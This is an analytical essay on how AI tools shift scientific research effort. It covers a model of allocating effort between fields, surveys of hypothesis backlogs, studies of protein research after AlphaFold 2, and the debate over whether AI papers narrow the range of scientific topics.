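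AI can therefore shift effort towards the fields it helps or towards those it doesn't. When s is 2, an extra researcher adds more in the faster field, which should get ten times as much effort as the slower one. When s is 0.5, an extra researcher adds more in the slower field, and the faster field should get about a third as much effort. The faster field still makes more than three times as much progress. The middle row matches Liu and Ma's simple rule, in which productivity doesn't affect the best shares of effort.

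Putting too much effort into the faster field can do more harm than putting in too little. If a funder puts 91% of effort into the faster field when s is really 0.5, the result is as bad as losing 84% of the money and dividing the rest perfectly. Putting only 24% into the faster field when s is really 2 is as bad as losing 47%. A funder who doesn't know s therefore has some reason to keep supporting the slower field.

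Nobody has a good estimate of s for whole sciences, though Jones gives reasons to think it is low. People who want to live much longer in good health need progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions, because any one of them can kill or disable. Similarly, industries where productivity grows slowly hold back overall growth more than fast ones raise it. Agrawal and colleagues expect the same effect to limit how much AI raises economic growth. Within a discipline, s is probably higher. For example, two enzymes in the same disease pathway may be alternative drug targets, so a pharmacologist loses little by picking the one that AI models predict better. If so, the best response to AI would be to concentrate effort on fewer topics within each discipline while moving money towards the disciplines that AI helps least.

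Scientists and funders may not respond in that way. If researchers' careers depend on publishing, they gain by moving to whatever research AI has made faster, even if society already has plenty of it. The formula also leaves out spillovers and the high price of changing field that Myers measured.

The same algebra applies to tasks inside a laboratory, where Jones's θ equals 1 − 1/s, so the median field's θ of −1 corresponds to an s of 0.5. When machines in such a field become ten times better at their tasks, a laboratory should cut its spending on those tasks, relative to the rest, to about a third of its previous level and put most of the money saved into work AI can't do.

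### Backlogs of untested hypotheses

If bottlenecks are as strong as Jones believes, scientists who use AI should now be producing ideas faster than they can test them, and many report that they are. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in a study also titled *AI in Science*, analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, listed more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and surveyed over 600 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted over two years towards later stages such as experiments, according to Hall, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

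The answers vary by field roughly as the model implies. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and close to a third did so in the physical sciences and engineering. Checking AI's output takes time in every field, and nearly half of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time on it. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking.

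The survey is moderately good evidence that the tasks within a field hold each other back. It recruited scientists through online panels, which may have brought in too many keen AI users, and people are poor judges of how much time they save. Fewer than half said that their bottleneck had moved to a later stage. Codreanu and colleagues also didn't assess the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, though Codreanu told Gamble that many seem worth considering. If most are poor, leaving them untested would do little harm. The survey also can't show how far whole fields substitute for one another, because it asked scientists about their own work and not about how funders divide money.

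Records of scientists' AI use are consistent with the survey and show that scientists currently use AI most for work they can do at a desk. Jones and colleagues sorted about 207,000 research sessions for Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), whose main figures appear in a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers, but their field accounted for 32.7% of the research sessions on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Chemists and medical researchers used Claude less than their numbers would suggest. Gathering data takes up 28.6% of research time but accounted for under 12% of sessions. At OpenAI, Liao, Shan and Chatterji found in *Science at the Frontier* (2026) that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

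Jones and colleagues also present scenarios, not forecasts, for how AI could change research output in each field. With current abilities, it could roughly double output in statistics and computer science. According to Radar Digital's summary (2026), output in those fields could rise 15 or 16 times if AI took over every step that needs no physical work, while laboratory work would hold back biology and chemistry. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports that Jones and colleagues estimate today's AI could take over between 27% and 52% of the researchers' hours in a new study, with a median of 38%. In Jones's example, a tenfold rise requires about half, which only the top of that range reaches.

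A growing backlog makes each extra experiment more valuable, which strengthens the case for spending on laboratories. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for governments and funders. But money can't clear the backlog quickly. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who builds AI research systems, told Hall that laboratory robots are so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, that animal work is much harder to automate, and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. A fund that wants more animal or patient studies will mostly have to pay for people, and training them takes years.

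## Protein science after AlphaFold

In July 2021, Google DeepMind released its AI system AlphaFold 2, and anyone could look up a good estimate of a protein structure that might have taken a laboratory a year to work out. Economists have since treated the release as a natural experiment because few biologists had expected it, the tool does one well-defined task, and it added far more to what biologists knew about some proteins than about others. Economists can therefore compare how research on different proteins changed.

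### What AlphaFold 2 made available

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, called the protein's structure, which largely determines which other molecules the protein can bind and so what it does. HIV, for example, needs an enzyme called HIV-1 protease to multiply. Crystallographers published the enzyme's structure in 1989, chemists designed molecules to fit into it and block it, and the US drug regulator approved the first of these drugs in 1995.

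Biologists can easily find the order of a protein's amino acids, because DNA encodes it and machines read DNA cheaply. Finding the protein's structure is much harder. A laboratory has to get living cells to make the protein, then purify it, and usually crystallise it and scatter X-rays off the crystal, though some laboratories freeze the protein and use an electron microscope instead. A single structure can take years and cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Most attempts fail. Even the Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme that solved structures in bulk, succeeded with fewer than 3% of its chosen proteins, according to Mohnen and Gans (2026) in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*. After five decades, biologists had about 130,000 distinct structures, covering less than 0.1% of known proteins.

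Starting in 1994, researchers tested methods for predicting protein structures in a contest held every two years, using proteins whose structures laboratories had solved but not yet released. The organisers scored each prediction out of 100 and considered a prediction scoring 90 to be as accurate as an experiment. Until 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020.

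AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 experimental structures. It infers a protein's shape mostly from evolution, by comparing the protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids far apart in the chain tend to change together, they are probably next to each other in the folded protein, and enough such pairs determine the shape. The model gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, and biologists usually rely on the predicted position of the chain where the score is 70 or more.

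In July 2021, DeepMind published AlphaFold's code and put about 365,000 predicted protein structures in a free online database, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later the database held more than 200 million, nearly one for every known protein. Biologists could download these structures, so they didn't need the computing power to run the model.

### Structural biologists kept doing experiments

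Hill and Stein first studied structural biologists, whose work AI seemed to have automated. Journals require these scientists to deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. After removing near-duplicates and COVID-19 proteins, Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024. The rate of deposits did not fall after AlphaFold 2's release in July 2021, and neither did the number of papers reporting these structures in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. For over 60% of the last deposits in this period, scientists had collected the data after the release, so they were not just finishing old projects.

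Structural biologists also kept working on much the same mix of easy and hard proteins. AlphaFold 2's average confidence score for the proteins they solved dropped by only one point, while scores typically vary by about ten points from protein to protein. Averages can hide smaller shifts, however. Hill and Stein cite Jerry Qian (2026), who found that within narrow classes of proteins, structural biologists moved away from those that the model predicts best.

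Predictions made experiments easier, which is partly why they did not replace them. Most crystallographers now recover the wave information missing from X-ray patterns by molecular replacement, which is quicker than Perutz's heavy-atom method. They take the known structure of a similar protein as a first guess, use it to fill in the missing information, and correct the guess until it fits their data. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins must share at least 30% of their sequence.

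To solve a protein's structure by molecular replacement, crystallographers need a first guess at that structure. Before 2021, they were about 40 percentage points less likely to use this method on proteins with no solved relative than on other proteins. AlphaFold 2 gave them a first guess for almost any protein, and by early 2024 the gap had shrunk to less than 10 points. Among structures solved by molecular replacement for which the first guess was reported, more than half of those without a solved relative now started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of the rest.

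Experiments also provide information that predictions lack. AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need its shape with a drug attached. Confident predictions can also be wrong. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared predictions with about 100 experimental structures and estimated that 10% of the amino acids placed with very high confidence were in meaningfully wrong positions. In Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists, quoted in the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's *What Was AlphaFold?*, 29% said they never trusted predictions enough to skip an experiment, 42% said they usually didn't, and 6% said they did always or most of the time.

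A less flattering explanation is that structural biologists may carry on with these experiments after the results have stopped being worth the cost, because they have spent years learning to do them and many have permanent jobs. Hill and Stein point out that the results are still in demand at leading journals. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because editors and referees often come from the same field and may be just as slow to change.

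Laboratory researchers seem to spend less of their time determining structures than they did before AlphaFold 2, though the number they solve has held steady. Hill and Stein's survey found that the share of their time fell from 47% to 40%, according to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, which is strongly critical of the AI industry. If the researchers remember correctly, AlphaFold 2 has freed some of their time for other work.

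Other economists have compared scientists instead of proteins. In *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (2025), David Ampudia Vicente and George Richardson found that researchers who built on the tool submitted structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than those doing ordinary structural biology. Google DeepMind supported the study, as the Innovation Growth Lab discloses. The study matched researchers with similar earlier careers, but scientists who adopt a new tool early may have been about to do more work anyway. Yu, in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, partly avoids this problem by comparing all structural biologists, whether or not they used the tool, with other life scientists. Structural biologists published no more papers than before, though their new projects received 10% more citations.

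The higher rate among users is compatible with Hill and Stein's flat total. About a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 came from papers that cite AlphaFold 2. If the scientists behind those papers had all become 45% more productive because of AlphaFold 2, the total would have risen by only about 7%, which would be easy to miss in counts that vary from quarter to quarter.

### More research on neglected proteins

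Far more biologists use protein structures than solve them. To find out whether those users changed what they studied after AlphaFold, Hill and Stein examined 546,646 proteins with AlphaFold predictions in Swiss-Prot, a database whose curators read the literature and link papers to the proteins they concern. About 92% of these proteins had no experimental structure. The other 8% already had one, so a prediction added little to what biologists knew about them.

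Hill and Stein left out papers on determining structures and compared how fast the rest of the research grew for proteins with and without a previous structure. After the release, research on proteins without one rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on the others, depending on how one counts papers about several proteins. By 2024 the relative rise had reached 35% to 40%.

Hill and Stein's estimates imply that the database recorded fewer papers a year for both groups after 2021, about 39% fewer for each previously solved protein and about 26% fewer for each unsolved one. Much of this decline is probably because curators had not yet caught up with recent papers. If they caught up faster on one group than on the other, the comparison between the groups would be biased.

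By these estimates, research effort also shifted modestly toward unsolved proteins, whose share of papers rose from about 45% before the release to about 50% after it. Unsolved proteins had far fewer papers each than solved ones, but there were over eleven times as many of them.

One of these papers came from the laboratory of Andrea Pauli, who studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Pauli's team knew that a protein on the egg, Bouncer, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predictions led them to suspect that three sperm proteins join to bind it. One of the three, Tmem81, had no experimental structure and no known role in reproduction. Further experiments supported the idea, and the team published the results in *Cell* in 2024.

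Hill and Stein have two good reasons to credit AlphaFold 2 with the wider shift. Research on solved and unsolved proteins had followed similar trends before the release, and papers on unsolved proteins cite the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers on solved ones. However, few papers in either group cite the AlphaFold papers, and the overall share was only about 2% by 2024.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found a similar shift in different data in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. They used a language model to identify 248,191 biomedical papers that probably drew on knowledge of protein structures. The share of these papers about genes whose proteins had no experimental structure had been falling for years, but it recovered after 2021 and by 2025 was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. The share did not recover among papers that mentioned genes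 but did not draw on structures. Work on previously neglected human genes also increased.

Hill and Stein compare AlphaFold 2 to a floodlight, as opposed to a streetlight that people search under because they can see there. It shifted research effort in several specialties in the same direction, though at different times. Studies of what proteins do shifted first, and studies of disease and of how proteins interact followed from about 2023. These correlated changes in effort need not mean correlated progress.

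### Drug development has not visibly followed

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so an early step in finding a drug is to test which small molecules bind to a given protein. Hill and Stein counted such tests in ChEMBL, a public database, and found no shift towards proteins that had lacked a structure. Their best estimate is a relative rise of 2%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only about 1% of the proteins had any tests and the margin of error runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%. Hill and Stein therefore can't rule out a shift as large as the average one in basic research. Drug companies also keep many of their tests secret. Medical patents referring to the newly predicted proteins rose by 5% to 10% at most, according to the AAUP-NC project's account of another version of the study. By contrast, patent applications more than double within five years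 when geneticists link a gene to a disease.

A US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of these. This suggests that the limit was not that the proteins useful for medicine already had structures. Hill and Stein think it more likely that drug developers first need to know what a protein does in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. Missing structures were a bottleneck for some basic biology, but only one of several obstacles for drug developers.

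In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Hill argues that fully automating any single task would not meaningfully change the rate of drug discovery. Jones's model gives a similar result when bottlenecks are strong. Basic research on how proteins with newly predicted structures contribute to disease has grown since 2023, so drug developers may still start working on these proteins in a few years.

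### Did structural biologists move into unfamiliar territory?

The studies disagree most about the researchers who solve protein structures. Sun and colleagues tracked 245,396 experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank. They called a structure novel if the archive held nothing from the same group of similar proteins before the previous year. Proteins in a group share about 70% of their sequence. Before AlphaFold 2, the share of novel structures in an average project fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. Afterwards the decline stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued.

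The change came mainly from proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts with confidence, and mainly from papers that cite the tool. Those papers covered 38% more novel proteins than other papers of the same period. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson suggest that good predictions may have reduced the risk. But scientists with unfamiliar proteins also have the most reason to use AlphaFold, so the choice of protein may explain the citation rather than the reverse. The share might also have levelled off anyway, since no share can fall in a straight line for ever. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories were also reopening after the pandemic.

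In a study presented at a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Mohnen and Gans compared proteins by coverage, the share of a protein's amino acids for which the model's confidence score is at least 70. They tested whether experiments on proteins with high coverage grew faster after the release than experiments on proteins with low coverage. Average coverage across the 530,495 proteins they studied is 87%. The table gives the estimates for a fully covered protein compared with one that has no coverage.

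| Structures deposited | Change after the release |
|---|---|
| All structures | +41% |
| Further structures of a protein already solved | +64% |
| A new shape of a protein already solved | +41% |
| First structure of a protein | −31% |
| First structure in a family of similar proteins | −49% |
| A fold new to the archive | −62% |

These estimates suggest that structural biologists studied familiar proteins in more depth. Mohnen and Gans worry about the effect on later AI models, which will be trained on the structures that scientists deposit now. Those structures will include plenty of examples of known proteins changing shape or binding to drugs, but fewer examples of proteins from unexplored families. A laboratory has little reason to care, because better training data would mostly benefit others.

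The sizes in the table are less certain than the general pattern. Hardly any proteins have coverage near zero, so the full comparison relies on extrapolation. Between the top and bottom quarters of proteins by coverage, the difference is 14% for all structures and 21% for further structures of solved proteins. Proteins with high coverage also tend to have many relatives, which may have made them attractive to study. When Mohnen and Gans treated 2016 as the release year, they still found a fall in first structures, so they conclude only that first structures did not rise. The same doubt applies to the fall in new families, since each of those structures is also a first structure.

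The 41% rise in the table can be consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total, because Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with one another, and their method removes any change that affects all proteins equally. Suppose laboratories do 1,000 experiments a year, half on well-predicted proteins and half on poorly predicted ones. If 85 experiments move from the second group to the first, the well-predicted proteins get 585 and the others 415, which is a 41% difference with no change in the total.

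The conflict with Sun and colleagues over novelty is harder to resolve, but it comes partly from definitions. Sun and colleagues can count a protein as novel even if it shares 60% of its sequence with a solved one, while Mohnen and Gans would put it in a known family. Mohnen and Gans also found that good predictions slightly raised the number of first structures among proteins with close solved relatives and lowered it among remote ones. Structural biologists may therefore have been choosing new proteins that are closely related to solved ones, which Sun and colleagues would count as exploration and Mohnen and Gans as filling in known families.

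The samples differ too. Mohnen and Gans include only proteins that were in Swiss-Prot before 2017, while Sun and colleagues include almost everything in the archive. The conclusions also depend on interpretation. *Folding Knowledge*, an abstract on Mohnen's website that uses the same idea of coverage, concludes that AlphaFold 2 may have broadened scientific opportunity.

The evidence that research effort has spread is strongest for biologists who use structures, because two teams reached similar results from different records. Nobody has found a general move away from experiments among researchers who solve structures, and it remains unclear whether they are exploring more widely.

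### Why other fields may respond differently

All of these shifts were between topics inside biology, and there is less evidence on movement between disciplines. Hill and Stein cite Gabriel Cavalli (2024), who found that some biologists' laboratories, themselves working on protein prediction, hired more computer scientists after the first AlphaFold. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) estimates AlphaFold's effect on how often structural biologists worked with computer scientists, and reports that it shrank between 2022 and 2024. The suggested reason is that the tools became easier to use, so biologists no longer needed the help. AI may therefore bring knowledge into a field while giving its researchers less reason to work with people outside it.

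AlphaFold 2 also had two advantages that are rare in other sciences. Structural biologists had spent five decades building a public archive in a standard format, and they had a contest that showed everyone when a method worked. DeepMind then chose to give the results away. But it released AlphaFold 3 in 2024 through a restricted server for non-commercial use, and it has since split up the AlphaFold team.

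Sun and colleagues propose that an AI tool will draw effort towards unfamiliar topics when it raises the chance of success proportionally more there than on familiar ones. Suppose a biologist has a 60% chance of solving a familiar protein and a 10% chance of solving an unfamiliar one. A tool that raises these chances to 66% and 20% gives the biologist more reason than before to try the unfamiliar protein, because it doubles the chance of solving that one and raises the other chance by only a tenth. If the tool raises them to 90% and 11% instead, the biologist has more reason to stay with the familiar protein.

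AlphaFold 2 learned general patterns of folding that hold for proteins unlike those it was trained on, so it may have helped most in the areas biologists knew least about. Many other AI tools probably work best where data are already plentiful. Across 41 million papers, research that used AI covered a narrower range of topics than research that did not.

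## Forty-one million papers: does AI narrow science?

Hao, Xu and colleagues made that comparison in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which *Nature* published in January 2026. The team, based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the University of Chicago, found that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't, and receive 4.84 times as many citations. Yet AI papers cover a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. They see a conflict between what helps a scientist's career and what helps science. Their results are good evidence that AI papers resemble one another, but much weaker evidence that AI has narrowed science as a whole.

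### How the team found the AI papers

Hao and colleagues selected 41.3 million English-language papers published between 1980 and 2025 from OpenAlex, a free database of research literature. Most of the papers are in medicine and biology, and the rest are in physics, materials science, chemistry and geology. The team left out mathematics and computer science because researchers in those fields develop AI itself. It also left out the social sciences and humanities.

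The researchers trained a language model called BERT to tell from a paper's title and abstract whether the paper uses AI. They first trained it on about 26,000 papers from AI journals and conferences and about 291,000 others. They used this version to find more journals and conferences that mostly publish AI work, then retrained the model on the longer list. Twelve experts checked 1,320 papers, with three judging each one. The model's F1 score against their verdicts was 0.875. F1 penalises both missed papers and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

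The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total, using a broad definition of AI. Two of the most common methods in these papers are support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901.

AI papers are so rare that even a small rate of false alarms would matter. If the model wrongly flagged one ordinary paper in 500, that would add about 82,000 papers, more than a quarter of the AI group. But such mistakes would probably make the two groups look more alike, hiding a difference rather than creating one.

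### Measuring how much ground papers cover

A second language model, SPECTER 2.0, turns each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers. These numbers place the paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on related subjects lie close together. Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a discipline, averaged their positions to find the centre, and measured the distance from the centre to the furthest paper. They call this distance the knowledge extent:

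knowledge extent = the largest value of ‖pᵢ − c‖, where c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i, c is the centre and n is the number of papers. The researchers call the result a "diameter", though a distance from the centre to the edge is strictly a radius. They repeated the draw 1,000 times, did the same for papers without AI, and compared the medians. The batches must be equal in size because a larger batch is more likely to include an outlying paper.

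The AI batches had a smaller extent in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The overall difference of 4.63% is in distance, so it doesn't mean that AI papers cover 4.63% fewer topics.

The measure also depends on only one paper, the one furthest from the centre. Suppose five papers lie along a line at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, with a centre of 4 and an extent of 4. Another five lie at 0, 5, 5, 5 and 10, with a centre of 5 and an extent of 5. The second batch counts as broader, although three of its five papers are about the same thing. Hao and colleagues therefore also calculated the entropy of each batch, which is higher when papers are spread evenly over the space. AI papers had lower entropy in every discipline, so they are more clustered as well as smaller in extent.

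The result held when the team used a different formula for distance, reduced the number of dimensions, or kept only the 23.6 million papers that also appear in Web of Science, a more selective database. These checks don't fix a more basic problem, which is that the team selected AI papers because their titles and abstracts resemble those of other AI papers, and then measured how similar their titles and abstracts are. Any group of papers that share a method might look narrow on this test. For example, a thousand biology papers that all use mice would probably cover less ground than a thousand random ones, but few people would conclude that using mice narrows biology.

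A fairer test would compare AI papers with papers that share some other method. Hao and colleagues did something like this for citations, using papers with "nano" in their titles. Nanotechnology papers lost their citation advantage as they aged, while AI papers kept theirs.

### What scientists gain by using AI

If AI helps a career, scientists have a reason to move to topics where they can use it. In a raw comparison, AI papers receive 98.7% more citations a year than other papers. Junior scientists who use AI take 7.3 years on average to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for the rest. Teams that use AI are also smaller, mostly because they have fewer junior scientists. The average AI paper has 1.99 junior authors, compared with 2.89 on other papers.

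The threefold gap in publications greatly overstates how much AI increases a scientist's output. Hao and colleagues count anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI user, so people who publish a lot have more chances to qualify. Suppose every paper had a 1% chance of using AI. A scientist with 3 papers would have a 3% chance of counting as a user, and one with 30 papers would have a 26% chance. AI users would then have published more papers on average, even if AI had helped none of them.

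The paper's supplement has a better comparison, in which Hao and colleagues matched scientists who took up AI in the third year of their careers with others who had done about equally well until then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were receiving 24% more citations a year and publishing 10% more papers. As with AlphaFold 2, early adopters may already have been more ambitious, so even these figures may overstate AI's effect.

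Other evidence also suggests a smaller citation advantage. In *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, a working paper for the European Commission, Bianchini, Di Girolamo and colleagues (2025) studied about 3 million papers in 80 fields. After allowing for field, year, and the number of authors and references, they found that AI papers received only about 3% more citations than other papers.

Researchers disagree in the same way about language models. In 2026 the economists Thomas Renault, Antonin Bergeaud and Clément Bosquet posted a formal comment on a study of scientific output since language models arrived. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) examines one way selection could produce the link between using these models and publishing more, and concludes that the link is robust.

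### Do abundant data explain the clustering?

Hao and colleagues think AI papers cluster because AI needs data, so scientists use it where data are plentiful. To test this explanation against others, they correlated the share of papers that use AI in each of 1,883 topics with other features of those topics.

| Feature of the topic | Correlation with the share of AI papers |
|---|---|
| Citations to its papers without AI | Under 0.1 |
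| How disruptive those papers are | Under 0.1 |
| How often its AI papers have funding | Under 0.1 |
| Mentions of data, 1980–2014 | 0.24 |
| Mentions of data, 2015–2022 | 0.36 |
| Mentions of data, from 2023 | 0.43 |

The first two rows suggest that AI is no more common in influential topics than in obscure ones, which seems to conflict with the paper's conclusion that AI work concentrates on popular problems. The funding row draws on 31 million acknowledgements of grants from more than 32,000 agencies. It compares how often AI papers in a topic have funding with how often AI papers elsewhere do. It doesn't measure how much money the topic gets, so a large budget could draw AI users to a topic without affecting this number.

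Hao and colleagues judged how much data a topic has by how often words such as "data" and "dataset" appear in its titles and abstracts. Scientists who use AI write these words often, so a topic with many AI papers will score highly even if it has no more data than other topics. This effect would have grown as AI papers became more common, which could help explain why the correlation rose. The size of a topic's public databases would be a better measure. Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation among topics.

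Another of their tests suggests that scientists' preference for topics with plenty of data isn't the only cause. They sorted papers into ten tiers by how much data each paper's topic had, and AI papers covered less ground than other papers in every tier. If the preference were the only cause, the difference should mostly have disappeared within each tier. Either the measure of data is too crude or AI papers resemble one another for another reason, such as their shared vocabulary.

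The explanation is still plausible. On that basis, Hao and colleagues expect AI-driven research to neglect questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are necessarily scarce. They propose AI that helps scientists gather new kinds of data as well as analyse the data they already have. According to the University of Chicago, they also think that models trained to produce likely outputs are well suited to recognising surprising observations, which could point scientists towards neglected questions.

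### Fewer links between papers that cite the same work

In a growing research area, scientists who build on the same discovery usually cite one another as well. Hao and colleagues measured this by taking all n papers that cite a given work and counting the citations among them, k. They divided k by the largest number possible:

engagement = 2k / [n(n − 1)]

If ten papers cite the same work, 45 citations are possible among them, and nine actual citations would give an engagement of 20%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers citing AI work, which would leave about seven citations in this example. The study calls the result "lonely crowds", in which many scientists build on the same famous paper without taking account of one another.

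They support this with 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same work, in AI research and elsewhere. Pairs with no citation between them (unlinked pairs) are usually further apart in subject than linked pairs. But the closest unlinked pairs are 77% closer together than the closest linked ones, which suggests that some scientists duplicate each other's work without knowing it. Part of this difference may be chance, since there are about ten times as many unlinked pairs and the closest of them would tend to be closer anyway.

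Lower engagement could also mean that AI methods have spread effort rather than concentrated it. Papers that cite an AI paper cover 3.46% more ground than those that cite other papers. A heart specialist and a plant biologist who use the same image-recognition method have little reason to cite each other. Highly cited papers would also tend to have low engagement, whatever their subject, because each citing paper has room for only so many references.

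### Why narrow AI papers need not mean narrower science

According to the abstract of the *Nature* paper, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". But the team compared batches of papers that use AI with batches of other papers. In a field that publishes 10,000 papers a year, about 75 would use AI at the average rate. Even if all 75 were about a single topic, the other 9,925 could still cover the same topics as before.

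AI would narrow a field only if scientists dropped other topics to write AI papers, or if those papers drew the rest of the field towards the same subjects. AI papers made up a small share of the total on average, so a large effect is unlikely for most of the period, though the share is now rising quickly. Researchers could test for narrowing by tracking the range of topics in whole fields over time and comparing fields that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

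The difference might also be an artifact of timing, because most AI papers are recent while the others are spread over 45 years, and one decade of science may cover a narrower range of topics than four. The team partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on 4.8 million papers published since 2023, and the results were consistent. This is also some evidence that the finding holds in the era of language models, which most of the AI papers in the full set predate. But the recent papers are too few, and cover too short a time, to show much about how language models affect careers.

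The comparison also doesn't measure movement between disciplines. Hao and colleagues compared biology research that used AI with other biology research, and did the same for chemistry. AI could have drawn thousands of chemists into biology without changing any of these results.

Even if AI narrows research within a field, that may not slow progress. Across 252 subfields, Hao and colleagues found almost no relationship between the breadth of a subfield's research and how disruptive or highly cited its papers are. They take this as a sign that diversity does no harm, but the result is also no evidence that it helps.

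The best reason to worry about narrowing may be that similar studies share the same mistakes. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) explores this with a simulation based partly on evidence that AI narrows research. In the simulation, AI lets scientists do more studies, which reduces random error, but it also makes those studies more alike, so their remaining errors no longer cancel out. The field's knowledge peaks at an intermediate level of AI use, and at a lower level in mature fields, where extra studies add little. The model also includes a tendency for AI to suppress findings of no effect. Full automation scores 0.56 with this tendency and 0.76 without it, on a scale where 1 means that the field's estimates match the truth. Because the harm from similar studies is an assumption of the model, the simulation shows how narrowing could hurt a field but not whether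 it has.

### New combinations and familiar topics

Other studies have found that AI papers are more original than other papers. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared about 698,000 AI papers from 2004 to 2024 with 430,000 others. It measured originality partly by whether a paper cites journals that scientists rarely cite together. AI papers were 16 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth of their field on this measure, after allowing for differences such as the number of references.

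Ding and colleagues warn that much of this may be automatic. A biologist who applies a computer-vision program to cells has to cite both computer science and biology, an unusual combination even if the idea isn't original. So they also checked whether papers introduced a new phrase that later scientists reused. The results suggest that how scientists use AI may matter more than whether they use it. Papers that simply applied an existing AI model had an advantage of only 2 percentage points on this test, compared with 10 points for papers that adapted a model to their own problem.

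Bianchini and colleagues also found more new words and phrases in AI papers. These papers differed slightly more than others from the most similar paper of the previous five years, which is evidence against the idea that AI users mostly repeat existing work. The advantage was large in research on cancer imaging and drug targets, where knowledge is scattered across several specialties, and small or even negative in fields such as project estimation. The researchers chose fields that use a lot of AI or publish a lot of papers, so their average may not hold for science in general.

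A paper can be unusual for its field and still closely resemble many other papers. Suppose 500 pathologists each publish a paper on using image recognition to find tumours on slides. Each paper scores as novel because it links two literatures that most pathologists never link, but all 500 make the same link.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) found this pattern in a much wider set of 227 million works from 46 fields. It used a language model to separate works that use AI as a method from those that only discuss it. Nearly 75% of the works using AI cite at least one work from computer science, compared with under 30% of the others. But they are no more likely than other works to cite any other outside field. AI has therefore connected many disciplines to computer science without doing much to connect them to one another. This common source of new methods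 could make their rates of progress rise and fall together, though citations alone can't show that they do.

Castro-Torres and colleagues also found that AI research is concentrated on fewer topics. In most fields, the five most common topics' share of AI works is about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other works. This is useful support for the *Nature* paper because the study identifies AI research in a different way and covers the fields that Hao and colleagues left out. Castro-Torres and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including the *Nature* paper, for covering only selected fields and so missing how much AI use varies.

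But their measure has part of the same vocabulary problem. Hao and colleagues show in their supplement that OpenAlex often labels AI papers in the natural sciences with subjects such as "Artificial Intelligence" or "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition". Papers on quite different questions may therefore count as the same topic because they use the same method. Research on protein structure after AlphaFold avoids this problem by counting which proteins biologists studied, and it suggests that they explored more widely.

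Attention to AI research isn't always a sign of quality. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that AI works are more likely than others to be cited soon after publication, but in the health and social sciences they are also more likely to be retracted. The retraction rate was highest in education, where journals retracted about 12 of every 1,000 AI works. In most of the physical sciences and engineering, where researchers develop AI methods as well as use them, AI works were no more likely than others to be retracted.

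### Which disciplines took up AI fastest

Computer science uses AI most. Castro-Torres and colleagues estimated how many of the 2024 works that reported a research method used AI.

| Domain or field | Share using AI in 2024 |
|---|---|
| **Physical sciences and engineering** | **10.7%** |
| Computer science | 23.5% |
| **Life sciences** | **4.4%** |
| Neuroscience | 10% |
| Ecology | Under 1% |
| **Health sciences** | **3.8%** |
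| Cardiology | 5.4% |
| **Social sciences and humanities** | **2.8%** |
| Business, management and accounting | 5.7% |
| Education | Under 1% |

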